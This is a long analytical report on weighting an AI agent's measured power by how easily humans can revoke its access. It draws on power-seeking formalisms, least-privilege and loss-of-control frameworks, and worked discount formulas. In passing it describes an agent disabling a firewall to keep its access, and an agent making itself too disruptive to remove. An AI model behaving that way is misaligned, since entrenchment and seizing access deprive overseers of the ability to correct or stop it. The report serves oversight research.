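# Revocability of granted access as a discount on an AI agent's measured power

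## Borrowed access, owned assets and binding commitments

A revocability discount is a reduction in the power that an assessor counts for an AI agent, made because humans can take back part of what the agent holds. An AI agent, as the term is now used, is a language model that has tools, credentials and an objective and chooses its own actions. Its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, gives it access to things like mailboxes, code repositories and payment systems. Revocation is the withdrawal of such access by someone entitled to withdraw it. Some access ends within seconds of the decision to revoke it, but other things an agent can come to hold, such as money controlled by a key that nobody else has, may never be recovered.

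Agents often have far more access than a given task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that uses its user's broad access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes only two read-only tools. Such excess is normal in computing. The paper cites an analysis of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privileges than they needed. Any inventory of an agent's access will therefore tend to be long, and how much power it implies depends on the weight given to access that the agent has never used and could lose at any time.

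### Why anyone would measure an agent's power

A measure of an agent's power can be used to limit that power. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's power in a given situation as the set of tools available to it. Its software runs on the server that supplies the agent's tools, predicts where the agent's next step would lead, and removes tools that could then cause irreversible harm. In the paper's example, an agent with an administrator account disables a firewall to keep its access. When the software removes the firewall tool, the agent instead configures the specific ports it needs.

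Another use is in training. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) raised the possibility of penalising models directly for seeking power. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) specifies a related technique, attainable utility preservation. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals and works out how well the agent could do on each after a proposed action, compared with a baseline action. The designer then adds up the differences, counting gains and losses alike, and subtracts a scaled total from the agent's reward. An action that greatly enlarges what the agent could do is therefore penalised even if it helps with the task.

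Measurement also allows comparison. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) put seven frontier models in charge of a simulated Linux system, defined the minimum permissions and resources that each task required, and looked for behaviour that went beyond that minimum. Over 2,800 tasks, their corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from zero to about 5% per model. A company choosing between two ways of deploying the same model has to make a similar comparison.

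Counting revocable access at full weight causes a somewhat different problem in each case. An operator who enforces a cap will refuse the agent some access that it could safely have had. The loss is less visible in training. If the penalty is the same whether or not overseers can withdraw a permission, the agent has no reason to prefer permissions they can withdraw. Two deployments with equal totals may also leave their operators in very different positions if something goes wrong, because one operator may be able to withdraw much more of the agent's access than the other.

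### Power and the things people count instead

The thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adopts a view of power as "the ability to achieve a range of goals". *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) uses nearly the same wording for human power, which it proposes AI systems should protect and increase. Power in this sense is how well an agent could achieve a wide range of possible goals from its present position. The mathematical version averages the best achievable result over many goals. Power depends on what the agent could do, whatever it does or wants, so an agent that never uses its payment rights still has some power because of them.

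This is hard to compute for an agent working in a company. The calculation requires a list of goals and the agent's best available course of action for each one. Finding that course of action requires a model of how colleagues, suppliers, software and other agents would respond. The work on human power assumes a decent model of the world, but practitioners rarely have one, so they instead use power proxies, which are countable things such as a budget or the number of credentials.

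Parkinson and colleagues propose an unusually explicit proxy, with weights of 1 for the right to read a resource, 3 for the right to write to it and 9 for the right to administer it. They charge the agent for every minute it holds such a right beyond a small free baseline. The charge for ten minutes of write access would be 30 units before surcharges, which grow with repeated requests and as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of rights. They acknowledge that the resulting number is not an objective measure of privilege. Administrators set it to rank alternatives and to charge more for the riskier ones.

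Counts like this can be too low. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) gives two reasons. An agent may have no access to sensitive data but have authority to approve someone else's access to it. Its reach may also depend on other agents it can influence, so a reviewer who checks permissions one at a time finds each harmless and misses their combined effect. A count may also be too high, because some of the access it includes can be revoked.

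### How assessors look at access now

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, offers the most usable current framework. It starts from the observation that experts do not agree on which capabilities or tendencies would let an AI system escape human control, or at what level. It is easier to check what a deployer gives the system, which the playbook sorts into deployment context, affordances and permissions.

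A system's deployment context consists of its environment and its use. An army might use one system to transcribe old documents and another to help select targets. Both operate in the same environment, but only the second is a high-stakes deployment. Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world, such as an internet connection or an email server. Permissions determine what it is authorised to do with them. A system might be able to read posts on a social media site but not have permission to publish any. If it has permission to publish but can't reach the site, it can't use that permission until someone provides a connection.

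Stix and colleagues recommend that the deployer ask whether the task needs each affordance and consider every action it could enable. The deployer should grant only the permissions the task requires, and weigh the benefit of each against the human oversight it removes. They also warn that future systems may persuade poorly informed users to grant more. This is sensible, but their guidance on affordances and permissions doesn't cover how quickly or reliably the deployer could withdraw a grant. Their scale for outcomes includes a related idea, rating a loss-of-control event by its severity and its persistence, meaning how difficult it is to interrupt the harm. A revocability discount would instead apply ease of interruption to each thing the agent holds before such an event.

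In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use a closely related scheme with three factors: criticality (how important the systems are with which the AI interacts), access (the channels and resources through which it can affect the world) and permissions. They point out that an agent with access to cloud computing, unlike a customer service chatbot, has opportunities to create new computing resources or copy out a model's weights. Criticality probably affects revocation too, since an organisation that depends more on the system an agent runs has more to lose by cutting the agent off.

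Other recent guidance does treat revocation as a condition on how to grant access. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would allow standing permissions for routine tasks of low criticality and high reversibility, and calls for automated revocation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to tie permissions to the current task rather than to a lasting agent identity, and to let authorised people narrow an agent's scope when needed. Such advice reflects the idea that what a permission means changes over time. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) uses the term "authority persistence" for credentials that outlast the interaction they were granted for. It distinguishes this risk from that of a long memory, because the agent may go on changing live systems after the policies and assumptions behind the grant have expired.

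### Three holdings with the same face value

A holding is anything that a proxy counts for an agent. Suppose that a company's purchasing agent has three of them, with a face value of $50,000 each:

- a token with which the agent can pay up to $50,000 from the company's account;
- a digital wallet containing $50,000, to which the agent holds the only key;
- a signed supply contract that binds the company to pay $50,000.

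The token gives the agent access that the company can cancel at any time, and the money remains the company's until the agent spends it. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, examine what makes such an arrangement a delegation. They consider who should decide whether a person may let an AI agent operate her account on a digital platform: the platform, the user, or a certification scheme that protects agents meeting set standards. They define a delegation right as the account holder's right to authorise an automated proxy to use privileges she already has. The right must be revocable and limited in scope, and she must remain the contractual principal. It covers only how she uses the account and adds nothing to what the account allows.

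Revocability is an important part of that definition. Zhang and Xu distinguish delegation from a transfer of the account, which changes who holds the entitlement. They argue that without the power to end the agent's access, delegation begins to resemble such a transfer, or else uncontrolled access by a third party. If the user cannot stop the agent from using the account, the fact that it is in her name has little effect on what happens in it. This is a conceptual argument that their economic model does not test, but it seems right, and it applies to the company's token as well as to a shopping account. On this view, the token belongs at the borrowed end of the scale only as long as cancellation works.

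Zhang and Xu also want cancellation to invalidate the credentials in use and stop pending automated actions, without requiring the user to give up the account itself. The last condition matters because a company that could stop its purchasing agent only by closing its bank account would hesitate to revoke the agent's access. For irreversible transfers and legally binding submissions, they want a separate confirmation each time, which amounts to conceding that revocation comes too late for those actions.

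The wallet is an asset that the agent alone controls. If nobody at the company can read the key and no bank or other intermediary can freeze the funds, the company has nothing to revoke. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes an extreme case. It is design fiction, written as a technical standard dated 2035 for blockchain agents that go on trading after their owners have died or lost their keys. It clearly illustrates a holding without a principal, but it is not evidence of how often this could happen.

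Humans may still be able to control the agent itself. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on the legal identity and liability of AI agents, argues that whoever controls an agent's resources has leverage over its choices, and that cutting off its computing power ends it. If the company runs the computers on which the purchasing agent depends, it can stop the agent from spending the $50,000, but that does not by itself get the money back.

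The contract is a commitment. The agent no longer has to do anything, because the supplier will deliver and send its invoice whether or not the agent still exists. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing outside the agent, those with an exact inverse, those that someone can only compensate for at a cost, and those that nobody can undo or make good. A draft order that the company can delete has an exact inverse. A contract that the company can buy its way out of is compensable, and one with no exit falls in the last class. In the running example, the contract has no exit, setting aside for now the grounds on which a court might release the company.

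A contract can count as part of an agent's power because it commits others to carry out what the agent has chosen. But it secures only the goods it names, while the same sum in the agent's wallet could serve many different goals. If power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, the contract gives the agent durable but narrow power. A discount for revocability would correct only for durability, so even a well-designed one would not account for this narrowness.

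A simple count ignores all of this and values each holding at $50,000, for a total of $150,000. If the company then withdraws every right it has granted, the token's value to the agent falls to zero, provided the cancellation works and the agent has not yet spent anything through the token. The wallet still contains $50,000, and the company still owes the supplier $50,000.

Should the token count for less than the other two holdings while it is still in force? And can its proper weight rise while the count stays the same? It can if the company's circumstances change, because the token's face value does not reflect them. If the purchasing staff have left and every order now goes through the agent, the company can cancel the token as quickly as before, but doing so would halt its own supplies. Entrenchment occurs when removing an agent becomes more disruptive in this way but its measured holdings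 do not grow.

Little has been published on exactly these questions, and no established measure of this kind exists for AI agents. The closest work is a proposal by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), *The Irreversibility Budget*. In its example, fifty agents may each place orders of up to $50,000, and their company tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. A price alert then makes it rational for all of them to buy at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge each action to a shared budget according to the loss that would remain after any possible compensation, recovery and revocation, so a cancelled draft, a completed order and a signed long-term contract use different amounts of it. In the simulation, a purchase uses 52% of its value, or $26,000 for a $50,000 order. When each order was checked only on its own, the agents exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, reaching 2.4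 times the limit on average, while the shared budget kept every run within it. The recovery rates are assumptions, so the result demonstrates the accounting method but provides little evidence of how much real companies recover.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's budget counts what agents do, so an unused token uses none of it, however much the agent could do with that token. Parkinson and colleagues do count rights that an agent merely holds, but their basic weights depend on the type of operation, not on how quickly or reliably someone could withdraw the right. They acknowledge that revocation takes time, and they would either ban authority whose misuse nobody can undo or require separate approval for each use. Giving standing access a graded weight based on how well humans can revoke it would require combining the two approaches. Most of the evidence for setting that weight comes from outside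 AI, in computer security, contract law, economics and bank regulation.

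## What formal measures of power say about access that humans can withdraw

An exact calculation of a real agent's power would make a revocability discount unnecessary, because the result would already depend on how humans respond to the agent. The formal definitions of power also show that anyone applying such a discount must choose which human response to assume.

### The best achievable result, averaged over goals

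Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether highly capable agents would tend to seek power whatever their goals, and for that they needed a definition. They model the world as a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. A goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to every state. Their measure, which they write as POWER in capitals, is:

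POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's present state.
- R is a reward function, meaning one goal the agent might have, and R(s) is the reward it assigns to the present state. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already there and has no control over it.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. A patient agent has a γ close to 1.
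- V(s, γ, R) is the highest total reward, with later rewards discounted by γ, that an agent with goal R could expect from state s.
- E is the average over goals, drawn from a distribution that the assessor chooses.
- (1 − γ) / γ rescales the result, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, where the agent can only stay put, POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can settle in either of two states, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

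The formula includes human actions in the rule that determines the next state. If someone cancels a token whenever the agent tries to pay, then trying to pay leads to a state in which no payment has gone out, and V is lower for every goal that needed the payment. V also depends on when humans withdraw access. Suppose a goal is worth 1 in every step in which some condition holds, and humans withdraw the agent's access after ten steps. If the agent can use its access to bring about the condition permanently in the first step, the formula gives 1. If the condition lasts only as long as the access does, then with γ = 0.99 the formula gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.10.

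Turner and colleagues also prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. Revocation therefore reduces an agent's power very little if the agent can reverse it this easily. For example, if an agent can always get a cancelled token reissued by asking once, and can hand it back just as easily, then with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, losing the token lowers its POWER by at most 0.01.

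All these numbers depend on the distribution over goals. If the assessor puts all the reward on the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues avoid this problem by proving results that hold for most distributions, but an assessor who wants a number for one agent has to pick a distribution.

### When other people's behaviour is part of the position

Stavrianos and Turner (2021), in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, bring other people into the definition explicitly. Their example is a team project. You can do best if your teammates follow your every instruction and worst if they sabotage you. Usually the truth is somewhere in between, because they have aims of their own. The definition fixes how the others behave and asks how well you could then do:

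POWER(i, σ) = E[max r(a, σ)]

Here i is the player, and σ (sigma) describes how everyone else behaves, including any randomness in their choices. For a given goal, r(a, σ) is the reward player i can expect from action a, averaged over the others' behaviour. "Max" takes the highest expected reward among the player's possible actions, and E averages that over the goals the player might have.

Turner first tried a worst-case definition, in which everyone else works against whatever goal the player has. In the discussion under the post, Turner explains that this was not quite right, and that the others' actual strategies are part of the player's situation, much as the current state is in the single-agent version. The two definitions differ greatly for revocable access, because under the worst-case one, access that a human could cancel in time would add nothing to an agent's measured power, however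 inattentive the human was.

The later definition is harder to apply. A commenter, adamShimi, objected that it adds the problem of inferring the others' strategies. For an AI agent, this means estimating how its overseers would behave in situations that mostly haven't arisen yet.

The post's main theorem says that in games where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their POWER adds up to at least that total. The two are equal only if everyone is responding optimally to everyone else, so any excess comes from mistakes. For example, two beginners at chess can both have the power to win, because the best play against either of them would win easily. Part of an agent's power may come from its overseers' errors, and better oversight would then reduce that power without changing the agent's credentials. But a company and its agent are rarely in total conflict, so the theorem is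 only suggestive here.

Turner mentions one kind of power that the definition doesn't cover, the advantage of committing first. In the game of Chicken, a driver who convincingly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. An agent would have a similar advantage if it made itself disruptive to stop before anyone considered stopping it.

Turner added a warning to a later copy of the post that it is a mistake to treat reward functions as specifying goals, because in training they mostly shape how a system learns. This seems to matter more for predicting what agents will want than for measuring their positions, because the measure requires a list of possible goals but not a theory of where an agent's goals come from.

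### A purchasing agent with three possible goals

Suppose the purchasing agent with the payment token has one of three equally likely goals: to finish a price comparison, order some parts, or pay a deposit to a new supplier. It can do the comparison from public information but needs the token for the other two. Success is worth 1 and failure 0.

If the company never revokes the token, the agent succeeds whichever goal it has, so its power is (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 1. If the company always cancels the token before the agent can use it, the agent can only do the comparison, so its power is 1/3. If the company lets orders through but blocks deposits, the agent's power is 2/3.

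| What the company does | Comparison | Order | Deposit | Agent's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never revokes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always revokes first | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Blocks deposits only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Revokes first half the time, at random | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

The agent holds the same token in every row, so counting its holdings gives the same result each time, but that result is accurate only for the first row. Anyone who counts a token at full weight assumes, probably without noticing, that nobody will interfere.

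Without a working token, the agent's power is 1/3, so the token adds 2/3 in the first row, nothing in the second and 1/3 in the last two. In those last two rows, it adds half as much power as it would if the company never interfered. A revocability discount is meant to estimate this fraction from facts about the holding when the full calculation isn't feasible. Applying the discount to a figure that already models the human response would wrongly subtract the effect of revocation twice.

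The fraction of power that cancellation removes depends on the probability assigned to each goal. If the agent wants the comparison with probability 0.8 and each of the others with probability 0.1, its power is 1 in the first row, 0.8 in the second and 0.9 in the third. Reliable cancellation then removes a fifth of its power, instead of two thirds as before.

### Choosing which human response to assume

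*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023), an earlier paper on teams of learning agents, offers a compromise between assuming that humans will always step in and assuming that they never will. Its motivating example is an assembly line, where agents produce more than they would separately but any one of them can halt production. The paper defines one agent's power over another as how much the second agent's expected reward would fall if the first took the most harmful action available for one time step and then returned to its normal behaviour. Power regularisation means training each agent to maximise its task reward minus λ times the power that others have over it.

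Li and Dennis prove that this is equivalent to training in a game where, with probability λ, a teammate turns hostile for one randomly chosen step. In their simplest example, a risky move earns 3 but lets the other player reduce that to 0, while a cautious move earns 2 whatever happens. The risky move has an expected payoff of 3 − 3λ, so the cautious move is better when λ is above one third.

They also tested the idea in a simulated kitchen. Two cooks produce the most soup if one of them uses a shared pot, but the other can then spoil the soup with a wrong ingredient. With λ at 0.25, their more direct training method cut the task reward from 104.9 to 94.4 and each cook's exposure to the other by about 60%. In a second version, a wrong ingredient caused an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. Cooks trained only on the task had an average exposure of more than 100,000 from a single bad step,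 though this varied enormously between runs. Cooks trained with the power penalty had an exposure below 150.

An assessor can treat the human response in the same way, by assuming the response they expect and allowing a probability λ of a different one. Suppose the company normally cancels the token before any use but fails to do so with probability 0.1. The agent's power in the three-goal example is then 1/3 + 0.1 × 2/3 = 0.4. If the assessor instead expects the company not to cancel the token, with a 0.1 chance that it cancels before any use, the agent's power is 0.93. The token and λ are the same in both calculations, so the result depends mostly on which response the assessor regards as normal. This is a weakness, but the assessor does have to write the assumption down.

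Their definition lets a teammate misbehave for only one step, and they leave longer deviations to future work. This is reasonable if humans can cut off access almost at once, but it understates the harm if cancellation takes a day and the agent acts every few seconds. They also apply the penalty in every state, including those reached only after something has gone wrong. Otherwise the agents would stop guarding against a teammate that had just failed. An assessor makes a similar mistake by assuming that a second cancellation will work perfectly after the first has failed.

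### Likelihood of interference or ability to interfere

Suppose the purchasing agent has worked for a year and nobody at the company has ever wanted to cancel its token. Does the token count in full toward the agent's measured power, because cancellation is unlikely, or for very little, because the company could cancel it at any moment? Political philosophers have debated much the same question about people.

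Brian Barry's "Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?" (1980) distinguishes getting what you want from being able to bring it about. Barry defines a person's power as the ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been "in the direction he desires", as quoted in *Power and Luck* (2012), an article on the website of the social theorist Steven Lukes. Someone whose wishes match what would have happened anyway is lucky.

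POWER does not distinguish between outcomes an agent controls and outcomes that happen to suit it. Suppose that the company's staff would order the parts themselves if the agent didn't. An agent that wants the parts ordered then gets that outcome even after the company cancels its token. Its measured power without the token rises from 1/3 to 2/3, although it controls no more than before. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), a paper on AI systems that can only give advice, objects more generally that a state has high POWER if it gives an agent high reward whatever the agent does, even though this involves no steering. Comparing the agent's power with and without the token removes the effect of this luck, which is a reason to discount individual holdings rather than the agent's total.

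Barry also attacked the "resource account" of power, which infers what people can do from their resources, much as a power proxy does. Dowding (2003) defends the account in *Resources, Power and Systematic Luck*, arguing that his own definitions produce fewer anomalies than Barry's and are a better basis for empirical research. He also defends the idea of systematic luck, roughly the luck of people who regularly get what they want because of their position in society. An agent that keeps its token because its work suits everyone seems to be lucky in this way, but the label fits less well if the agent helped to arrange the circumstances that suit everyone. *Power and Luck* criticises how both Barry and Dowding try to separate power from luck.

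Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another by having an arbitrary power to interfere with them, even if the first person is kind and never uses it. On this view, someone who lives at another's discretion is unfree, however unlikely interference is.

Moen contrasts this with the "pure negative" view of Hillel Steiner, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer. On that view, you are free to do something as long as no one prevents you, so someone merely having the power to interfere does not make you unfree. Carter can still explain why domination is bad. In a passage quoted in *Freedom and Actual Interference*, he says that dominated people are less free because they are more likely, other things being equal, to suffer constraints. Harbour (2012), in *Non-domination and Pure Negative Liberty*, finds Pettit's response to Carter and Kramer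 problematic because it faces a dilemma. One side of the dilemma is to concede that domination doesn't limit your freedom if you regard it as consistent with your best interests.

These theories are about people, but an assessor can borrow their rules for counting without supposing that an AI agent has any freedom worth protecting. The rules give very different answers for the token that nobody wants to cancel:

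- If the assessor uses the overall chance that the company cancels the token on a given day, say 1% for any reason, the agent's power in the three-goal example is (1 + 0.99 + 0.99) / 3, or 0.99.
- If the assessor asks how likely cancellation is given what the agent is trying to do, the answer depends on the goal. Suppose that the company is happy with orders but would stop nine out of ten attempts to pay a deposit. The agent's power is then (1 + 1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.70.
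- If the company's ability to cancel in time is enough to make the token count for nothing, the agent's power is 1/3.

The first figure applies the probability view poorly. The company has left the token active because the agent has behaved acceptably, and that record gives little evidence of what the company would do if the agent stopped behaving acceptably. Power concerns all the goals an agent might pursue, including unwelcome ones, so the relevant probability is the conditional one, the chance that the company would revoke the token if the agent behaved unacceptably. This is also the probability for which a company in this position has the least evidence.

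Pettit's test, applied to the agent, has a yes-or-no answer: the company either can or can't take the holding back at its discretion. The token then adds nothing to the agent's measured power, and the wallet whose only key the agent holds counts in full. A graded discount therefore fits Carter and Kramer's view rather than Pettit's. Grading also seems right for safety purposes, because assuming the worst case for the agent means assuming the best case for its overseers. An assessor who did so would stop counting dangerous access as soon as someone installed a cancel button, even if nobody was watching.

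Pettit's concern has more force when applied to the humans. If an agent could do serious damage before anyone could stop it, the company depends on the agent's goodwill, even if the agent has an excellent record. Harbour's dilemma also applies, because a company may see an agent's unchecked control as consistent with the company's interests. If that were enough to make the control harmless, the assessment would leave out the agent's ability to interfere, and would do so in just the cases where nobody is inclined to test it.

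### Why no single number ranks every position

After deciding which human response to assume, an assessor still has to choose a distribution over goals. Tarsney (2025) shows in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that ranking every position by power requires this choice.

Tarsney describes a position by the set of probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could bring about from it. In the simplest sense, one position gives more power than another if its set contains everything in the other's set and more. This comparison needs no assumption about goals, and it ranks the first three rows of the example. If the company never cancels the agent's token, the agent can do everything it could do if the company blocked deposits, which includes everything it could do if the company always cancelled first.

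The last two rows both have a power of 2/3, but neither set of possibilities contains the other. An agent that wants to pay the deposit would prefer the company that revokes at random, while an agent that wants to place the order would prefer the company that blocks only deposits.

Tarsney proves that no measure can avoid such cases. No ranking of all positions guarantees that an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions, and equally likely to choose either when they are tied. The proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose three suppliers are competing for a contract. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two with a 1/2 chance each. In the other, it can raise one supplier's chance to 3/5, leaving the others with 1/5 each.

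An agent that is content with every supplier except one does better with the veto, which guarantees it a supplier it wants, than with the boost, which gives it a 4/5 chance. An agent that wants one particular supplier does better with the boost, which gives it a 3/5 chance rather than 1/2. Tarsney calls these agents "easy to please" and "hard to please". Judging which position gives more power requires knowing something about which kind of agent is more likely.

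If revocation only removes options, a revocable holding never gives an agent more power than the same holding would if it were permanent, so its discounted weight can safely lie between zero and the full weight. Comparing a broad token that the company may cancel with a narrow contract that the company can't escape is much harder to justify, because each may allow something the other doesn't. An assessor who adds up discounted holdings of different kinds is relying on some view about which goals matter and ought to state that view.

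Tarsney allows an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such a position is close to the best available for almost any goal. This power can rest entirely on other people's deference. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that if any one of them suggested different toppings, the rest would go along. Each friend therefore has absolute power over the pizza.

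If overseers would approve anything an agent asked for, the agent has this kind of power over whatever they control, no matter how good their tools for revoking its access are. The agent lacks this power if they have approved everything so far only because they liked what it asked for, though the records of past approvals could look identical in both cases.

### What humans can guarantee

Oberman avoids the distribution over goals by asking what a person can secure whatever the other party does. In the model, an AI adviser sends messages, and ε (epsilon) is the share of the person's behaviour that follows them. For each thing the person might value, Oberman takes the person's best plan against the most harmful messages the adviser could send:

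W(x, ε) = max over plans, min over messages, of V

Here x is the current state and V is the total value the person can expect. A person has more power in one position than in another if W is at least as high for every possible set of values, and higher for some. Like Tarsney's, this ranking leaves many pairs of positions unranked. Oberman gets a single number by using what the person values at the start. This choice is easier to defend for a human with known aims than for an AI whose goals are uncertain. Oberman measures the adviser's own power by how far it could move events from the course they would take without it.

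In the smallest example, the person chooses in each round between a valued task worth 1 and an easy alternative worth 0. The person can guarantee only 1 − ε per round, because the adviser might direct every choice it influences towards the easy alternative. Suppose the adviser always recommends what the person would have done anyway. The person then gets the full 1 in every round but can still guarantee only 1 − ε, because the person could not resist if the adviser's behaviour changed. Oberman presents this as a quantitative version of Pettit's view.

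Small amounts of influence can add up over many rounds. If a person can get at most 1 in the first round, and each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the most they can get in total is 10. Oberman's bound on the loss from rerouting 5% of what happens in each round is 5, half of that maximum.

The same kind of test applies to the purchasing agent from the company's side. Suppose the company has $200,000 in its account and the token allows payments totaling up to $50,000. Whatever the agent wants, the company can guarantee keeping $150,000 if it cannot cancel the token, and $190,000 if it can cancel after the first $10,000 has gone.

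But using the company's best plan assumes that the company will cancel whenever it should. To account for any reluctance to cancel, an assessor has to include the cost of cancelling in what the company values. If cancelling would halt purchases and cost $60,000, the company would be left with $130,000, less than the $150,000 it keeps by letting the agent spend up to the limit. Its best guarantee is then $150,000, the same as if it couldn't cancel. In this example, being able to cancel the token raises the guarantee only if cancelling costs less than $40,000.

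## A formula for the discount, with numbers

To weight a holding by its revocability, an assessor needs a rule for calculating D, the share of the holding's full power that still counts, from facts such as how quickly the company could cancel the holding. The two models below are illustrations built for this report from standard results in economics and statistics. Neither is an established measure, and the inputs are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

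### Revocation that arrives at random

Suppose a holding is worth v per day to the agent, who discounts future access at a rate r per day. A day of access t days from now is then worth ve^(−rt) today. With r = 0.01, this value falls by about 1% for each day of delay. Adding up all future days gives v/r, so if v is $100, permanent access is worth $10,000.

Now suppose that revocation arrives at random at rate h, so that on each day the agent still has access, the company withdraws it with a probability of roughly h. Statisticians call h a hazard rate. The chance that the access lasts at least t days is e^(−ht), and multiplying each day's worth by that chance gives v × e^(−(r+h)t). The total falls from v/r to v/(r+h), and the share that counts is:

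D = r / (r + h)

With r = 0.01 and h = 0.05 per day, revocation comes after 20 days on average, and D is 0.01/0.06, or 1/6. The access is worth about $1,670 instead of $10,000.

The discount also works in discrete steps, which is how the formal definitions of power treat time. A chance h of losing access at each step changes their discount factor γ to γ(1 − h) for rewards that need the access. With γ = 0.99 and h = 0.05, the new factor is 0.9405 and the share that counts is 0.01/0.0595, or 0.168. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) interprets γ itself as the chance that the task continues for another step. On this interpretation, an agent with revocable access is in the same position as a less patient agent with permanent access.

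Economists have studied how people behave when their property is insecure. *Hazards of Expropriation* (2002), a study of villages in northeast China, estimated the hazard rate from records of how long households had kept individual plots that the village could reallocate. Households facing a higher risk used significantly less organic fertiliser, which improves the soil for a long time. *Discounting and Expropriation Risk*, which draws partly on a survey of people over 50 in eleven European countries, found that people discount the future more when their risk of expropriation is higher. This is some support for adding h to r. It doesn't give a value of h for an AI agent, but a company could estimate one as the Chinese study did, from how long its past grants lasted.

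D depends heavily on r. With h still at 0.05, D is 2/3 if r is 0.1 and about 0.02 if r is 0.001. A patient agent loses more from revocation because more of what it could achieve lies after the date access ends.

When h is uncertain, calculating D from the average h gives the wrong answer. Suppose the company is equally likely to never revoke anything (h = 0) or to revoke at a rate of 0.10. The average rate is 0.05, which gives a D of about 0.17. But D is 1 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, so its average is 0.55, and most of the agent's expected power comes from the case where the company never revokes anything.

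*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) explains that a constant, known hazard is also memoryless, so access that has lasted a year is exactly as likely to end tomorrow as access granted this morning. With an uncertain hazard, each day without a revocation is evidence that the rate is low. Fedus and colleagues use a 1998 result by Sozou for the case in which the assessor's uncertainty about the rate follows an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of keeping access for t days is then 1/(1 + kt), which falls much more slowly than e^(−kt) over long periods. With k = 0.05 and r = 0.01, D starts at about 0.30 and rises to 0.72 after 180 days without a revocation.

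That increase is hard to interpret because a record with no revocations is weak evidence of what the company would do if it had a reason to act, as with the token that nobody has ever wanted to cancel. The random-arrival model is reasonable for revocations unrelated to the agent's conduct, such as those caused by a budget cut or a change of supplier, but for safety purposes the assessor needs to know what happens after the agent misbehaves.

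### A clock that starts with the unwanted behaviour

The alternative is to start the clock when the agent begins to act against its principal's wishes. The delay model has four inputs:

- T is the revocation delay, the time from the start of the unwanted behaviour to the moment access stops working. It includes the time people take to notice and decide.
- w is willingness to revoke, the chance that people who have noticed the problem choose to withdraw access.
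- q is the reliability of revocation, the chance that an attempt takes full effect.
- r is the time-discount rate, as before.

If the agent keeps its access for good, it gets the full v/r. If access stops after T days, it gets only what those days are worth, which is (v/r) × (1 − e^(−rT)). The second outcome requires the company to try and the attempt to work, so it has probability wq, and the first has probability 1 − wq. Averaging the two and dividing by v/r gives:

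D = wq(1 − e^(−rT)) + (1 − wq) = 1 − wq × e^(−rT)

The term e^(−rT) is the share of the holding's value that is still to come when access stops, and wq is the chance that the company takes that share away.

The formula gives sensible values in the extreme cases. If nobody would ever revoke the access, or revocation never works, then wq = 0 and D = 1, so the holding counts in full. D is also 1 if the delay is endless. If the company always acts and revocation is instant and certain, D = 0. If the delay is zero but revocation sometimes fails, D = 1 − wq, and faster revocation cannot lower D below that value. The earlier three-goal example, in which the company failed to cancel the token with probability 0.1, has D = 0.1.

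The table shows D for r = 0.01 per day and w = 1, so that the company always tries.

| Revocation delay | q = 0.8 | q = 0.99 | q = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 1 hour | 0.200 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 1 day | 0.208 | 0.020 | 0.011 |
| 30 days | 0.407 | 0.267 | 0.260 |

At q = 0.99, cutting the delay from an hour to a minute lowers D by only 0.0004, from 0.0104 to 0.0100. Keeping the one-hour delay and raising q to 0.999 lowers D by 0.009, about 22 times as much. So once revocation is fast, making it more reliable lowers D far more than making it even faster. Delay and unreliability add equally to D when T is about one day for q = 0.99, or about 29 days for q = 0.8. If a company takes 30 days to react, raising q from 0.8 to 0.99 cuts D by about a third, but raising it further to 0.999 has almost no effect. With q already at 0.99, shortening that company's delay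 to a day would help much more, lowering D from 0.267 to 0.020.

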